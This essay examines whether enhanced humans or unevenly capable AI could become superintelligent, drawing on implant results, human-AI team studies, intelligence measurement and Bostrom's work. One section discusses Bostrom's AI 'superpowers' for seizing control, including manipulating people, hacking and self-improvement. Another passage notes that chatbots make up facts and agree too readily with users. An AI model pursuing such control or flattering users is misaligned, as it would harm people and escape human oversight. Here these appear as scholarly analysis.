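Bits per second are also a poor measure of how good a decision is. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one item from about a million, but choosing the right item may take great insight or none. A small signal can direct a large amount of work, as with the steam engine in Ashby's comparison. A ten-word instruction can start an AI agent on a task that takes hours, so knowing which instruction to give probably matters more than sending it faster.

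### What have implants done for patients?

Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, which record the activity of nearby neurons. A computer learns which patterns of activity go with which intended movements. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, 21 people had received the implant by January 2026, and the company's trials were all for patients. Patients at first control a cursor by trying to move a hand, and after a few minutes many no longer think about the hand.

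Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) cites Neuralink's figure of 8 to 10 bits a second for an able-bodied person using a mouse. Several patients had reached or passed that range, one within a week. In a 2017 study that Popular Science describes, the best of three patients reached 3.7 bits a second. The improvement is large, and some people with paralysis can now match able-bodied mouse users.

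Speech implants record from areas that control the tongue, lips and larynx, and don't pick up stray thoughts. *Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова* (2026) explains that the user has to try to say the words or deliberately imagine saying them. The next table compares speech implants with typing implants, which detect attempted finger movements. Its bits-per-second figures use Zheng and Meister's method for English text, so they aren't directly comparable with the cursor figures.

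| Implant | Words per minute | Bits per second | Words wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrainGate, typing (2026) | 22 | 1.8 | 1.6% |
| Neuralink, typing (2026) | 40 | 3.3 | not given |
| Stanford, speech (2023) | 62 | 5.2 | 23.8% |
| Neuralink, speech (2026) | 75 | 6.3 | 5.8% |
| University of California, San Francisco, speech (2023) | 78 | 6.5 | 25% |

The BrainGate row shows the result for the better of two patients, both of whom used the device at home. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports that they needed as few as 30 sentences to calibrate it. 江流川 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, notes that Neuralink's speech result comes from one patient's first week, and that the company had not published a full paper or explained whether 75 words a minute was an average or a maximum. 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破*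 (2026) adds that Neuralink plans to include only about six people in the trial, which mainly tests safety.

A patient at the University of California, Davis provides better evidence that such a device can be useful every day. He has ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. By June 2026, he had used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months, according to 江流川. Constantin (2026) reports in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* that he could work full time.

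More electrodes have not led to proportionally faster speech. The San Francisco device had 253 electrodes, about a quarter as many as Neuralink's, yet its user was slightly faster. The comparison is imperfect because the two devices record in different ways and the San Francisco device made many more mistakes. But the result fits Jiang's expectation that better signals mainly reduce errors, while speed depends increasingly on the user's own pace.

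Paradromics claims a much higher rate for its 421-electrode implant, more than 200 bits a second with a delay of 56 milliseconds. This figure comes from a benchmark in sheep, in which a computer worked out from the animals' brain activity which sounds they were hearing. The benchmark measures how much the device can record, and the company warns that the result will not carry over directly to other uses. Angle compares a good implant to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture even though a number plate contains only a few characters. That is a good reason to build better implants for patients, but it doesn't suggest that the user has more to communicate.

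Merge Labs, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, hopes to communicate with neurons using molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes. This might reach far more of the brain with less damage. The company announced about $250 million in funding in January 2026, but what it announced was a research programme, not a working product.

The nearest thing so far to Musk's symbiosis is a Neuralink prototype that Chip.pl describes in *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026). A patient who had lost his speech used his implant to phone his wife and to give commands to the AI agent Grok, which can carry out tasks on a computer. This restores a great deal to him, but a healthy person can already do both by talking.

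Some implants have improved memory. In 2018, Hampson and colleagues reported stimulating the hippocampus, which is important for memory, in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes there for medical reasons. The stimulation imitated brain activity from the patients' own successful attempts to remember, and their scores on memory tests rose by about 35%. But the study was small, and many people with epilepsy already have memory problems. Better recall also need not improve reasoning, as the training experiments showed, and nobody has shown that an implant makes a healthy person reason better.

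### Could one brain use more connections?

Benson-Tilsen doubts that connecting a brain to a computer would help much with difficult problems. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he argues that programmers don't know how a computer should process a brain's signals to return something useful for thinking. Brain tissue, however, already organises itself usefully when its parts are connected, so he suggests adding connections between brain areas. Electrodes would record signals in one area, transmit them by wire or radio, and reproduce them in another.

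The idea comes from comparing human and rodent brains. About half of the human brain is white matter, the long insulated fibres that connect distant regions, compared with about a tenth of a rodent's. These fibres take up a lot of space and energy, so evolution presumably expanded them because long-range communication helps thinking. Benson-Tilsen guesses that wires would be faster than the fibres and take up less room.

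Benson-Tilsen thinks that a major effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million connections, whereas current implants provide fewer than 10,000. His estimate is rough but not unreasonably high, since a single optic nerve has about a million fibres and the bundle that joins the two halves of the brain has around 200 million. Surgeons can't just insert more electrodes, because he says current ones kill more neurons than they record. A person with a million electrodes could therefore lose over a million neurons, all in the areas the implant was meant to improve. Electrodes also wouldn't reproduce the signals that neurons send back across their connections, which may be important for learning.

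Linking two people's brains might take only about a hundredth as many connections. The two could exchange ideas faster than by talking, perhaps including ideas they could not yet put into words. They would first have to learn to interpret each other's signals because, as Bostrom points out, brains do not represent information in a shared format. Benson-Tilsen is not sure that the pair would become much better at philosophical problems. Existing links are far simpler. In a 2019 experiment called BrainNet, two people used scalp electrodes to send a third person a single yes or no on whether to rotate a falling block in a game like Tetris. The third person received each answer through magnetic pulses to the brain and made the right choice about 81% of the time.

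### When did people stop helping chess computers?

People can use an external tool without surgery, and chess provides a long record of how they perform with computers. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computer help they drew 3–3. The computers let both players avoid tactical mistakes, so Kasparov's superior calculation gave him much less of an advantage.

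In 2005, an online "freestyle" chess tournament allowed any combination of people and machines. Several grandmasters entered with computers, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three ordinary computers. They were good at judging which program to trust in each kind of position and at checking the programs against one another. Kasparov concluded that weak players who used computers with a good method could beat both a strong computer alone and strong players who used their computers less well.

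This advantage disappeared as the programs improved. There was no single match that ended it, but by the late 2010s a top program playing alone was at least as good as the best pairs. The strongest programs now have ratings roughly 700 points above the best human players. In the standard rating formula, the weaker player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(700/400)) ≈ 0.017

or about one draw in 30 games and no wins. A person can only improve on such a program by overruling it, which helps if she can tell when it is wrong. If she overrules it 20 times and is right three times, the pair will usually play worse than the program would have alone.

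Top correspondence chess players, who have days for each move and may use computers, now draw nearly all their games. A human partner can add very little to programs that almost never lose.

### Are people and AI better together?

Other work might leave more for a person to do than chess, which has fixed rules and a clear result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

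The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, working with the AI improved their results by 0.46 SD, but when the AI did better, adding a person made its results worse by 0.54 SD. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and both together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and both together 90%. People who know a subject well are probably also better at telling when to trust the AI. Most of the experiments used older systems that only gave a prediction or recommendation, so their results are a baseline for today's assistants, which can also explain, write and act.

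Experiments with language models have often found the same problem. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who used their normal resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In a later trial with 70 clinicians, a system designed for collaboration helped more, raising their accuracy from about 75% to between 82% and 85%, but the AI alone still scored about 90%.

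The public had even more trouble using language models. Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used their usual methods, such as a web search. Users often left out important details, and a faster link between brain and computer would not have helped them know which symptoms mattered. They also often failed to pick the right suggestion from the model's answers.

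These models are all weaker than the best ones available now. A stronger model can give the customer better advice, but it also gives her fewer chances to improve on what the model would have done alone.

### Why does more code not mean as much more software?

Tests like these have a definite answer, whereas most jobs consist of many steps. According to a summary by MIT Sloan in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and approve it. The title of a study of a company's "2x" mandate, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026), points to the speed of human review as another likely obstacle.

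A formula in *Leverage Laws* (2026), a framework for work with AI agents, shows why Musk's faster output might not help much with this:

time = αI / ρ_in + (1 − α)I / ρ_out

Here I is the total information that the person and the agent exchange, and α is the share the person sends. She sends at a rate of ρ_in and takes in the agent's replies at ρ_out. Suppose they exchange 10,000 bits, and a tenth of those are her instructions. If she speaks at 20 bits a second and reads at 40, she spends 50 seconds on instructions and 225 on reading. An implant that sent her instructions instantly would save 18% of the time. These rates are illustrative, and the formula leaves out the time she needs to judge whether the agent's work is good.

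People can also misjudge how much a tool helps them. In a 2025 trial, the research organisation METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 experienced programmers. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. When METR tried again with newer tools, its estimates pointed towards a real speed-up but were too uncertain to rule out no effect, partly because many programmers did not want to do their tasks without AI.

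### Who has become more capable?

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a tool can be part of a person's mind. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while his friend Inga remembers it. They thought that Otto, like Inga, believed the museum was at that address even before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her, and that it would be arbitrary to discount the notebook because it is outside his head.

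Clark and Chalmers did not think every tool becomes part of its user's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, consults it easily, trusts it automatically, and accepted each entry when he wrote it down. An AI assistant could meet the first three conditions, but it does less well on the last because it gives its user answers she has never considered. The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reject the whole argument because, in their view, depending on something in order to think does not make it part of one's thinking.

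Without settling that dispute, we can test what the customer can do when the tool is taken away. Bastani and colleagues tested nearly a thousand Turkish school students who had practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students with a standard chatbot did 48% better during practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam where nobody had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar effect in 52 programmers learning to use an unfamiliar set of tools. Those who had used AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who had not.

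Machines sometimes leave people better at a task. Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players over 71 years and found that their decisions improved after AI programs became superhuman in 2016. Professionals can't consult a program during a game, so they must have learned something they could use on their own.

Removing the tool is a harsh test of what a person can accomplish, since even a good engineer would do worse without paper. It can also be impractical with an implant that the user never switches off. A useful alternative is to give someone else the same tool. Anyone who copies a top chess program's moves can beat the world champion. Putting the program in a beginner's head would make this more convenient, and the moves might even feel like her own ideas. But any other beginner with the same implant would play just as well, and neither would be any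 better at making decisions outside chess.

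## Can uneven superhuman strengths add up to superintelligence?

Suppose the customer at the Center for Mind Design returns until she has had nine enhancements. She now calculates, remembers, reads and plans far better than anyone alive, but her judgement about other people has not improved. Whether she counts as superintelligent depends on how much that judgement matters and whether her nine enhanced abilities can make up for it. AI researchers already face this problem, because today's systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

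### Savant systems

Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, calls an AI "hyperintelligent" if it is either a superintelligence or a savant system. A superintelligence outsmarts people in every way, while a savant system far exceeds them at some tasks but has serious deficits at others. She counts chatbots such as ChatGPT as savant systems. They can write ten pages in seconds, but they also make up facts, agree too readily with their users and sometimes behave erratically. They combine information from many subjects, and increasingly from images and sound as well as text, so they are not narrow in the way a chess program is.

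Schneider thinks a savant system could become superintelligent without first matching a normal person on every mental task, a level she calls "strict AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Many writers instead expect AI to reach the human level first and superintelligence soon afterwards. Even if developers fixed all of a chatbot's weaknesses, it would still write ten pages in seconds. They would have to make it worse at writing to match a normal person, and they have no reason to do that. Schneider doesn't predict that savant systems will become superintelligent. She mentions consciousness, emotions and morality as subjects in which AI might remain deficient.

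A savant system that became superintelligent would have lost its deficits along the way, so it would no longer be a savant system. Schneider's argument shows that the system's strengths never have to come down to the human level, but not that they can compensate for remaining weaknesses.

The customer has a stronger claim to superintelligence than a savant system does. She started with a normal human mind, so if none of the enhancements did harm, her weakest ability is still at the human level, while an AI's can be close to zero. The only doubt about her is whether being ordinary at something disqualifies her.

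### Can we rank all minds on one scale?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree with Schneider about savant systems, and also argue that any single scale of intelligence would depend on choices that reasonable people could make differently. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments, and call it more general when the range of goals and environments is wider. To measure that on a single scale, someone would have to list the possible kinds of task, decide how much each one matters, measure a mind's performance on all of them and combine the results. Because each step involves such choices, two equally sensible models could give the same mind very different scores. People cannot detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think we rarely count this against our general intelligence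 only because we happen to care about other tasks.

They call a mind "familiar" to the extent that it thinks as we do and "strange" to the extent that it does not. AI is the strangest intelligence so far, since evolution did not shape it and it does not work like a brain, so it should make mistakes that few people would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle. They think one ridiculous mistake does not show that a system is unintelligent, just as optical illusions do not show that people are unintelligent. They also think uneven AI is much more likely than AI that outperforms us at virtually everything, because people will probably keep some advantages as long as the two kinds of mind work differently.

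This prediction is less convincing for an enhanced person, whose brain works much like everyone else's and who keeps whatever advantages people have over machines. Superintelligence also allows some unevenness, because Bostrom's definition requires superiority in "virtually all domains of interest". A mind that was worse than people only at recognising faces in bad light would probably still qualify.

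For ordinary people, a single scale is less arbitrary than the argument suggests. Any two of the ten tests described earlier correlate at .49. If one psychologist scores people on five of them and another uses the other five, the two sets of totals will correlate at about .83. If the tests were unrelated, that correlation would be zero. Because human abilities tend to go together, people who disagree about which ones matter will still mostly agree about who is clever.

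Enhancing abilities separately would undo this agreement. If the customer's arithmetic improved by 5 SD and nothing else changed, the psychologist whose tests include arithmetic would report a gain of about 20 IQ points, while the colleague would report none. The general factor is therefore a good reply to Chilson and Schwitzgebel only for people as they are now, not for those who have improved one ability at a time.

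Some comparisons do not depend on how we weight the abilities. A mind that scores 3 on each of two abilities is better than one that scores 2 on each, whatever the weights. But a mind that scores 5 and 1 is better than the mind with two 3s only if the first ability gets more than half the weight. So even without a scale that ranks every mind, we can call a mind superior to another if it is better at everything. The customer is superior to her former self in almost this sense, since nine of her abilities have improved and the tenth is no worse.

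Outranking everyone else in this way is much harder, because she would have to beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best negotiator at negotiation. A sceptic could also keep dividing abilities more finely until someone beat her at one of them, such as guessing what their own sister will say next. If two minds had an even chance of being ahead on each of ten unrelated abilities, a given one would lead on all ten only once in 1,024 comparisons. With 30 abilities, it would be about once in a billion. Real abilities are related, and people don't choose enhancements at random, but the calculation supports the view that uneven minds will be more common than minds superior in every respect.

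### How the rule for combining abilities changes the verdict

Suppose an ordinary person scores 1 on each of ten abilities. The customer scores 100 on nine and 1 on the tenth, while a rival who spread her purchases evenly scores 20 on all ten. There are several reasonable ways to combine each set of scores into one number.

| Rule | Customer | Rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 90 | 20 |
| Geometric mean (multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root) | 63 | 20 |
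| Harmonic mean (ten divided by the sum of 1/score) | 9 | 20 |
| Minimum | 1 | 20 |

The customer wins easily under the first two rules and loses under the others. An average lets strengths make up for any weakness. If her tenth ability fell from 1 to 0, her average would drop by only 0.1, but her geometric mean would drop to zero. The minimum rule counts only her weakest ability, so her nine enhancements don't raise her score.

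The right rule for judging an enhanced person's overall ability depends on what she is trying to do. If she can choose her own work, her best ability may matter most, even if she is ordinary at everything else. A pilot should be judged by something closer to the minimum rule, which is based on the weakest ability, because excellent eyesight doesn't make up for being unable to lower the landing gear. Superintelligence is supposed to cover virtually all domains, which include both kinds of work.

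The scores are also artificial. We can say what it means to read 100 times as fast, but nobody knows what it would mean to have 100 times as much judgement. This is a bigger problem for the average than for the geometric mean. Measuring one ability in different units would multiply everyone's score on it by the same factor, which could change who has the higher average but not who has the higher geometric mean.

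*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores real AI systems by averaging across ten abilities, each worth up to 10% of the total. The abilities come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that has influenced almost all the major IQ tests. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

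| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

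Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total could be misleading. A system could reach 90% and still be unable to store any new long-term memories, a condition they compare to amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, similarly objects to giving every ability equal weight. A system that scored 90% on speed would earn nine points towards AGI even if it remembered nothing from one session to the next. The total also depends on which abilities are counted. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the human framework lists 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks's team excluded six physical or sensory ones, which a person seeking enhancement would presumably still want.

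On a stricter reading of the definition, a system must match people on every ability, whatever its total score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) uses this reading and concludes that the systems tested in 2025 do not qualify. On either reading, the framework measures equality with people rather than superiority. GPT-5 already has the full 10% for mathematics, so proving theorems that no mathematician could prove would not raise its score. Likewise, an adult who scored 100% before nine enhancements would still score 100% afterwards.

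Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, combined the same scores in other ways. GPT-5 gets 58% as an average (a point more than in the original), 16% as a geometric mean and 0% as a harmonic mean. The 16% is an artefact of how Fourati handled GPT-5's zero for storing memories. Any zero makes a geometric mean zero, so he replaced it with a tiny positive number. Replacing it with 1% would have given about 39%. He also simulated a version of GPT-5 that scored 30% for storing memories, which adds only three points to the average but raises the geometric mean to about 55%.

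Fourati prefers stricter rules partly because human abilities correlate. But we can infer from the correlation only that very uneven people are rare, not how well such a person would do if someone created her. His better argument is that a weakness in something as basic as working memory can limit reasoning and learning, much as the weakest executive process limits performance in process overlap theory. This supports a strict rule for abilities that other abilities depend on, but not for all ten.

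### One slow step in ten

When someone must do the steps of a job one after another, the harmonic mean is exactly the right rule for speed. Suppose a project has ten steps that each take an ordinary person a day. The customer does nine of them a thousand times as fast, finishing them in 13 minutes altogether, but the tenth, winning the agreement of the people affected, still takes her a day. She finishes the project in a day and 13 minutes instead of ten days, so she is about ten times faster overall.

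Improving her strengths further would hardly help. If she did the nine steps instantly, she would save another 13 minutes, whereas doubling her speed at the tenth would save half a day. A tenfold gain is still impressive, and nobody else could match it. But most readers would expect much more from someone described as a thousand times faster than other people at nine tasks out of ten.

She may be able to rearrange the work so that it no longer depends on her weak ability. Faloon did something similar by storing digits in long-term memory because he could hold so few in short-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues describe similar workarounds in AI, which they call "capability contortions". A system that cannot form long-term memories can keep a very long text in its working memory, and one that recalls facts unreliably can look them up. They consider these methods inefficient and think relying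 on working memory would fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. So a workaround can make a weakness irrelevant to one task but leave it just as serious for another.

The customer could also hire a skilled negotiator for the tenth step, who might finish it in half a day. That would make the project almost twenty times faster than it was originally. The two would then be a very good team, but the slowest part of the work would still go at the speed of an ordinary human mind.

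### Could a few strengths build the others?

The best argument for narrow strength is that an uneven mind could use its strengths to develop the abilities it lacks. Bostrom distinguishes between a mind's direct reach, which is what it can do now, and its indirect reach, which includes what it could do with abilities it developed or minds it built. His three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, a person who thinks ten times as fast could find a fact on the internet about ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would be only a little quicker than one. But all three forms have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually create the others. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide to a later chapter of his book, applies the same reasoning to single skills, with the example of an AI very good at AI research that might use that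 skill to build the social skills it lacked.

Bostrom accepts that ordinary people have the same indirect reach if humanity can eventually build a superintelligence. Indirect reach alone therefore cannot make someone superintelligent, or we would all be superintelligent already. The argument is better understood as a claim about what an uneven mind could become, which depends on which abilities it starts with.

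In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers (2010) calls an ability self-amplifying if more of it brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to create systems that have it. His example is programming, since a better programmer might write a program that programs better still. Other abilities grow with a self-amplifying ability only if they are correlated with it. He finds such a correlation more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy. He also warns that correlations found in people may not hold in artificial systems, although his argument requires them to hold in only one type of system that we can build.

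Calendar calculation clearly fails this test. Being able to name the weekday for any date in history doesn't teach someone how to calculate faster, let alone how to improve her memory or judgement. Faloon's skill fails too, because repeating 80 digits did not help him invent a better way to repeat digits. Such skills might still help indirectly. If the customer earned a fortune from her calculations, she could buy more enhancements, but only those that other people had already developed.

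Research on enhancement itself is the most promising candidate. If the customer became much better at predicting how a change to the brain would affect thinking, she could design an improvement to her memory, use it in her research and then work on her judgement of other people. The first enhancement would not need to improve her other abilities, because she could improve each of them deliberately. The training experiments don't count against this route, because they tested whether practice on one task improves others by itself.

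But research on enhancement is probably not a single ability. The customer would need biology, statistics and engineering, and the judgement to recognise a result that is too good to be true. She would also need to persuade volunteers and regulators, and she is only ordinary at persuasion. Bostrom similarly worries that a machine that excels only at engineering might also need a broad range of abilities to interpret requests, deal with unexpected faults and obtain materials. The more abilities a successful researcher needs, the less this argument is about narrow strength.

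The research might also get harder as it advances. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, a physicist who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said this had happened in his field. The first team put a piece on a surface, attached a few wires and won a Nobel Prize. Some years later, a publishable experiment required a stack of several perfectly clean layers with precisely placed wires. A researcher in such a field has to keep improving just to make discoveries at the same rate.

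Chalmers discusses a case in which a 10% improvement in one generation leads to 5% in the next, then 2.5% and so on. The total gain would never exceed about 21%. If each generation improved on the last by 10%, the ability would be more than 100 times its starting level after 49 generations. An ability can therefore amplify itself at first and still fall far short of superintelligence, and nobody knows which pattern research on human enhancement would follow.

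### Power without all-round superiority

A mind might also become extremely powerful without being superior at everything. Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, manipulating people, hacking, technological research and making money. A skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do together, so being the best strategist alive would not be enough.

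Bostrom also asks what it would take to gain control of much of the accessible universe in the long run. He thinks human intelligence is already enough, and that some sets of skills would be too, even if they were strong in only a few areas. But he is asking about a "wise singleton", a decision-maker that has no opponents, never works against itself, and is patient and careful about risks to its survival. The customer, by contrast, has billions of potential opponents. Bostrom also assumes patience and care, but whether an uneven mind would have them is part of what we would want to know.

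In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one participant worried about a program that could only buy and sell shares, but did it so well that it acquired a large part of the world's wealth. Another replied that governments would close the stock markets before they let a single trader become so dominant. A narrow strength is easier to defend against when people can see where it comes from and can stop taking part in the activity it depends on.

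The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that much more intelligence would necessarily bring much more power. Bostrom pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis replied that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. If a superintelligence compared with us as an elephant does with a mouse, rather than as a person does with a mouse, we might have less to fear from it.

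Another participant suggested that humans owe their power to getting better at storing and passing on information, rather than to general intelligence. If that is right, one fairly specific improvement had enormous consequences, which supports the idea that narrow strength can be enough. But the consequences took many generations to appear, and they benefited people who could learn from one another, whereas the first person with slightly better language would have had hardly anyone to use it with.

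### What happened when AI improved unevenly

AI is the only case in which we can watch a very uneven mind improve. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the total score in Hendrycks's framework rose by 30 percentage points. More than half of that gain came from reasoning about new problems, visual processing and auditory processing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Some of the weakest abilities therefore improved fastest, but others, namely memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, scored the same in 2025 as in 2023.

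GPT-5's performance was also uneven within single abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues gave it full marks for transcribing speech and partial marks for the quality of its voice, but none for rhythm or musical judgement. It could recognise and generate images to some extent, but scored zero for reasoning about them.

Some weaknesses that looked fundamental have disappeared quickly. Schneider points out that natural language understanding was widely thought to be decades away, but developers achieved it within a few years just by making their systems larger. However, she suspects that making up facts is part of how language models work, because they extrapolate from patterns in their training data. Her suspicion fits the tests by Hendrycks's team, in which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero at avoiding such errors. These assessments predate the newest models, which may have closed some of the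 remaining gaps.

The comparison with AI suggests that a large gap in an uneven mind's abilities may not last, even when it looks fundamental, but also that progress on some abilities does not guarantee progress on the rest. It would therefore be as risky to assume that any particular weakness will last as to assume that all of them will disappear together.

A human brain might not improve in the same way. When developers find a weakness in a model, they can collect examples, train a new version and discard it if it is worse. They can also run many copies at once to see what works, whereas surgeons cannot test many versions of a patient's brain and keep the best. *Superintelligence 5* adds that digital minds can gain hardware without needing to fit inside a skull, and can have dedicated software for subjects that people must work through slowly.

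AI developers have also had an easier target for much of this period. GPT-4 scored zero on tasks that almost any adult can do, so there were plenty of human examples to learn from. But the customer's weakest ability is already at human level, and nobody could show her what judgement a hundred times better would look like. Chalmers expects the speed of biological processing, and perhaps the brain's architecture, to limit what people can achieve while they keep a biological core. He therefore suspects that enhancing brains is at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion.

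The customer does have one advantage over the systems in Hendrycks's table, because she can store new long-term memories and so learn from a failed negotiation. GPT-5 scored zero on this ability, although its total score was more than double GPT-4's.

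## Could a superintelligence think what no enhanced human could?

Every enhancement the customer at the Center for Mind Design has bought so far strengthens an ability people already have. Even if she bought every enhancement on offer, she could still lack an ability that the Center doesn't sell because no human has ever had it. If such abilities exist, a superintelligence that had them might differ from her in kind, and no improvement to her calculation, memory or judgement would remove that difference.

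Bostrom's idea of quality superintelligence, a mind that does intellectual work humans can't do in practice, depends on this possibility. Such a mind need not be better than us at the things we already do. Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, add that it must be at least as fast as a typical human mind. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom explains the idea by comparing humans with other animals, and people who have a particular mental ability with people who lack it.

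### Are there talents that no human has?

People with prosopagnosia can't recognise faces, even though they can see noses and mouths clearly. Many of them are highly intelligent, as the neurologist Oliver Sacks was. They have to work out who someone is from hair, voice or clothes, while most of us recognise a neighbour's face at once. Recognising faces must therefore take something besides general intelligence, presumably brain circuitry that does it quickly and without effort.

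Bostrom uses cases like this to argue that there could be talents no human has. Humans easily recognise faces, follow speech and judge how far away a branch is because our ancestors needed these abilities to survive. They never needed to understand a computer program with a million lines, or the interactions of ten thousand genes, so we work through those slowly, a few pieces at a time. A mind with suitable circuitry might see a flaw in the program as directly as we see that a friend is upset. It might do this with no more computing power than a human brain has, if that power were arranged differently.

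Humans plausibly lack some useful mental talents, since it would be an odd coincidence if one species had ended up with all of them. It is harder to say how much the missing ones matter, because people can often work around an ability they lack. People with prosopagnosia, who have trouble recognising faces, usually find ways round it, and programmers already use tests and other tools to find flaws they can't see.

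People can acquire a talent that nobody is born with. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for humans to have evolved circuitry for it, yet a practised reader recognises a printed word at a glance and can't help reading it. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene has argued that learning to read takes over part of the visual system that originally recognised other things. So even if no one has a particular talent yet, an enhanced human might still be able to acquire it.

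### Is a human mind a different kind of thing from an ape's?

The comparison with animals suggests a wider gap between enhanced humans and a superintelligence. Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), a short summary of Bostrom's book, attributes our dominant position to capabilities that other animals' brains lack. If strengthening an ape's existing abilities wouldn't give it those capabilities, strengthening ours might not give us the capabilities of a superintelligence.

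In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) dispute Charles Darwin's 1871 claim that the difference between human and animal minds is "one of degree and not of kind". They accept that many animals are good at learning about what they can perceive, but think only humans reason about relations between relations. A preschool child understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest looks nothing like a doghouse. They think logic and explanations that involve hidden causes, such as forces or other people's beliefs, also depend on this ability.

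Some animals seem to pass a test of this ability. An animal shown two identical objects, AA, should choose BB rather than CD. Shown two different objects, EF, it should choose GH rather than JJ. Chimpanzees, orangutans and a gorilla have managed this, and baboons and pigeons have passed versions with more objects. But Penn and colleagues point out that an animal could succeed just by noticing how varied each display looks, without any concept of sameness.

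In one experiment, two baboons and two people learned the task with sets of 16 icons, either all alike or all different. When the experimenters then reduced the sample to two icons, the people did about as well as before. The baboons still did well when the two icons were the same, but fell to chance when they were different. Entropy, a measure of variety, predicts this pattern. Identical icons have an entropy of zero, however many there are. Sixteen different icons have an entropy of log₂ 16 = 4 bits, but two different icons have only 1 bit. An animal that compares variety will find 1 bit much harder to tell from 0 than 4 bits, whereas someone who has the concept of difference can see that two things are different as easily as 16.

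Bownds (2008), in *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?*, describes the published replies to the article as mainly hostile and notes that several pointed to flexible reasoning about relations in dolphins and birds. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggests that animals might do better if they had the early experiences that prepare children for this kind of reasoning.

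Penn and colleagues accept that evolution has no unbridgeable gaps. They describe the break as a difference in how closely human and animal minds approximate a system that manipulates symbols according to rules, which makes it partly a difference of degree. In *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies*, Suddendorf (2008) argues that the gap looks like a break only because all our closest relatives have died out. If they were still alive, we might see a series of small steps between apes and humans. The customer might then also be able to cross a similar gap in small steps, but only if each step changed the right thing about her brain.

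### Could more neurons and more culture explain the gap?

In a passage quoted in *why are we so odd?!* (Penn, 2011), Darwin called the gap between human and ape minds "enormous". He thought it would remain immense even if an ape had been improved as much as the dog has been since its wolf-like ancestors, but that a difference this large could still be one of degree.

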